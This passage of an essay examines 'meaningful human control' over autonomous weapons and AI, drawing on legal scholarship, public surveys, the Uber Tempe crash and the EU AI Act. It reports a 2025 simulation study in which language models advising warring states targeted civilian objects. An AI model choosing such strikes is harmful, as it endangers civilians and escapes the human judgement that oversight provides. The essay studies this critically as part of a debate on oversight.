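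But on Wood's view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also has meaningful control over it and uses that control criminally. If that is right, we learn very little about whether an attack is acceptable from knowing that the weapon is under meaningful control, which is the loose side of the dilemma. Wood relies on the law to exclude bad attacks and assumes users act in good faith. A defender of tracking can answer that the shooter controls the gun but not where the bullets land, which is what matters to the people below.

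A better response is to deny the third premise. A judgement made beforehand, such as the decision to switch on a ship's gun, should count only if the commander could foresee what the weapon would strike. Using the gun over empty sea passes this test, while a day-long search of a whole province fails it. The hour over the town falls in between, and any limit set there will be partly arbitrary. Diplomats accepted such a limit when they required scattered mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. The dilemma therefore doesn't make the standard incoherent, but it shows that the standard needs thresholds, which states have not agreed on.

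### Protecting worse judgement

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller question whether human judgement deserves protection at all. Their reasoning can be combined into one argument:

1. Human control is valuable because it protects people from wrongful attacks.
2. Soldiers often judge badly in combat.
3. Machines could come to judge better.
4. If they do, insisting on a human decision will cost lives.

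Arkin argued that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, as Heyns conceded, and can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can. As evidence that human soldiers fall short, he cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He favoured a moratorium until machines could meet the legal standard. Heller argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, although psychologists have found that stress and bias distort real soldiers' reasoning.

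The second premise is well supported, but it mostly concerns people under fire. It counts against asking a frightened operator to approve a strike in seconds, but much less against having a commander set limits at headquarters the day before.

The third premise needs evidence from realistic targeting decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for the warring countries. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A measure of the civilian casualties the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

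These models are now old, and Drinkall compared them only with each other, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. But the large differences between models show that whoever chooses the software also chooses how much harm to civilians its advice allows.

Even if machines become better judges than people, human control need not lead to more wrongful attacks, because a rule can let a person refuse the machine's targets but not add any. A person with poor judgment may then refuse some lawful targets, which matters most in missile defence, but cannot cause a strike that the machine would not have made.

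### "Mindful" control and deliberation

Holland Michel would replace "meaningful" with "mindful". A mindful user is present and undistracted, and considers the target and its surroundings. Mindfulness also requires metacognition, an awareness of one's own state of mind, which lets users notice when they are too tired or biased to decide well. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to change the vocabulary, but suggests that investigators could use mindfulness as a standard and ask whether the user was attentive, trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly.

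Holland Michel says Drinkall wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human deliberation". Drinkall's paper presents deliberation more as a precondition for control, and treats the erosion of deliberation as one of the operational risks of software that advises commanders.

Both ideas address a real weakness, since a crew can have every means of control and never use any of them. But attention can't make up for bad information. An attentive analyst with only the outdated record could still have approved the school in Minab as a target. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but people judge their own attention and control poorly, so testers would still need something like planted false targets. Holland Michel also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If so, no crew could be mindful in the two seconds a ship's gun may leave, and requiring mindfulness would lead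 back to the strict side of the dilemma. *Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing "control" with "command", but that doesn't supply the missing thresholds either.

### What the public accepts

Supporters of the standard often assume that the public shares their unease. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this by surveying 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries in early 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives simple averages of the nine countries' mean ratings.

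| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses information | 5.27 (finds supply routes in satellite images) | 5.05 (identifies targets for future air strikes) |
| Recommends an action | 5.15 (suggests evacuation routes) | 4.92 (suggests attack options during combat) |
| Acts by itself | 5.10 (controls drones that disrupt communications) | 4.51 (detects and destroys enemy units) |

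The system that destroys enemy units by itself had the lowest average rating in every country, from 3.89 in the UK to 5.06 in Taiwan. Only the British average was below the scale's midpoint of 4. Having a system act independently instead of making a recommendation lowered the average by about 0.4 points for lethal uses and by less than 0.1 for non-lethal ones.

The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Average agreement ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, also out of 7. That is hard to reconcile with their neutral or mildly favourable view of a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the question about the machine described a defence system, and its "units" could be vehicles. People may also hold the principle less firmly than their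 answers suggest.

The survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and 28.5 percent of the French participants felt unable to judge any of the six uses.

Opposition to lethal autonomy on principle was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system, but barely with overall support for the six uses. The best predictor of overall support was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People seem to judge military AI partly by what they think of AI in general.

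### A car that did not brake

Researchers now apply meaningful human control to medicine, cars and AI in general, and automated cars show how far the tracking and tracing conditions apply outside weapons. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software didn't allow for pedestrians outside a crossing and never classified her as one. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to prevent erratic behaviour, and relied on a safety driver, who was looking at a phone.

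A person in the road is a decisive reason to brake, and the car didn't respond to it, so tracking failed. An attentive driver could have corrected this, like the guard beside the sentry gun, but a driver who wasn't looking could not. Tracing is easier to satisfy, because the driver knew the job was to watch the road and that others would blame a driver who didn't. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had declined to charge the company. As with the officer's mine, someone was responsible although the machine was not under meaningful control. Uber had also given the driver a task people do badly, watching for rare failures.

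It is easier to say whose reasons should count for a self-driving car than for a weapon. A passenger who is late has a reason to speed, and the car should ignore it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that society, not programmers alone, should decide whether a car in an unavoidable crash protects its passengers or pedestrians. A weapon is supposed to serve its commander's aims, so its designers can't ignore the user's reasons in the same way.

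### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

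- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or halt it, which Article 14(4)(e), as quoted by Nayak and colleagues, describes as "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces to a watchlist, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers training and authority.

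The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties to the uses it lists as high-risk from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't govern the munition over the town. But it is more concrete than the Geneva drafts about what the person in charge must be able to do. Skitka's experiments suggest, however, that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard.

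### When oversight excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of software used by governments, for instance in courts or welfare offices, and argued that such policies can do harm. Green found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies make a faulty system look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who checks it. Blame may then fall on a front-line worker instead of on the officials who bought the software.

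Green would make the agency justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both before adoption. The person would still be involved in the decision, but the agency could not use that person as a substitute for a sound system.

Green's argument applies directly to weapons. Few armies would defend target-selection software that is wrong one time in ten, but an army might defend the same software if an officer approved each target. By that argument, the army would first have to measure how many of the software's errors the officer catches.

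### A general rule for AI

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) credits Heyns with proposing in 2017 that meaningful human control should guide AI in general. The paper's own rule is narrower than its title suggests. It distinguishes systems that pursue set objectives, systems that adapt to their surroundings and systems that develop their own objectives, and it calls only the third kind "fully autonomous", and only when responsible human oversight is absent. The munition over the town pursues an objective that its commander set, so this rule wouldn't forbid it, even though its crew may be out of contact. The paper does regard lethal weapons that merely adapt as a grave threat without responsible human oversight.

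Liu and Xu would instead give people more authority as the risk rises. AI could handle routine tasks such as data entry by itself. For moderate risks, such as moderating online content, it would make proposals under human supervision. In high-risk uses, including surgical robots and autonomous weapons, it could only support a human decision. This is a sensible default, but some high-risk decisions are too urgent to wait for a person. Automatic emergency braking, for example, saves lives because it doesn't wait for the driver to decide.

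AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, present the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check, reviewing one hour of its work takes more than five and a half hours. People can't supervise every step, but they can set the kinds of limits that apply to munitions, such as restrictions on what the agent may access, how much it may spend and how long it may run. They can then focus on reviewing actions that can't be undone.

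Checking each action separately also misses harm that only the whole series causes, as with the AI secretary that Baum and colleagues describe.

Sometimes people can reverse an action instead of reviewing it first. For example, Nayak and colleagues apply their control score to software that recommends posts on a large platform. The software scores badly on time to intervene, because users see a post as soon as the software ranks it, but well on override, because the company can undo a ranking change within minutes.

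### What is peculiar to killing

Most of the practical lessons apply to both weapons and civilian AI. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from civilian tasks, and the people overseeing either kind of system need time, information and authority. Civilian activities such as surgery and driving can also cause irreversible harm, including death.

The main difference is that when a car kills someone, it has failed, whereas an anti-personnel weapon that kills a soldier has done what its user wanted. If automated cars proved to kill far fewer people than human drivers, most of the case for keeping a driver would disappear. The same finding about weapons would resolve worries about mistakes, but not Heyns's question about people the weapon kills as intended.

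The person affected also has less recourse. A rejected job applicant can complain, and a company or civilian agency that reviewed a decision badly may still be able to correct it. Someone whom software wrongly marks as a fighter usually doesn't know it, can't correct the record and won't be alive to appeal, so only human review before the attack can help them.
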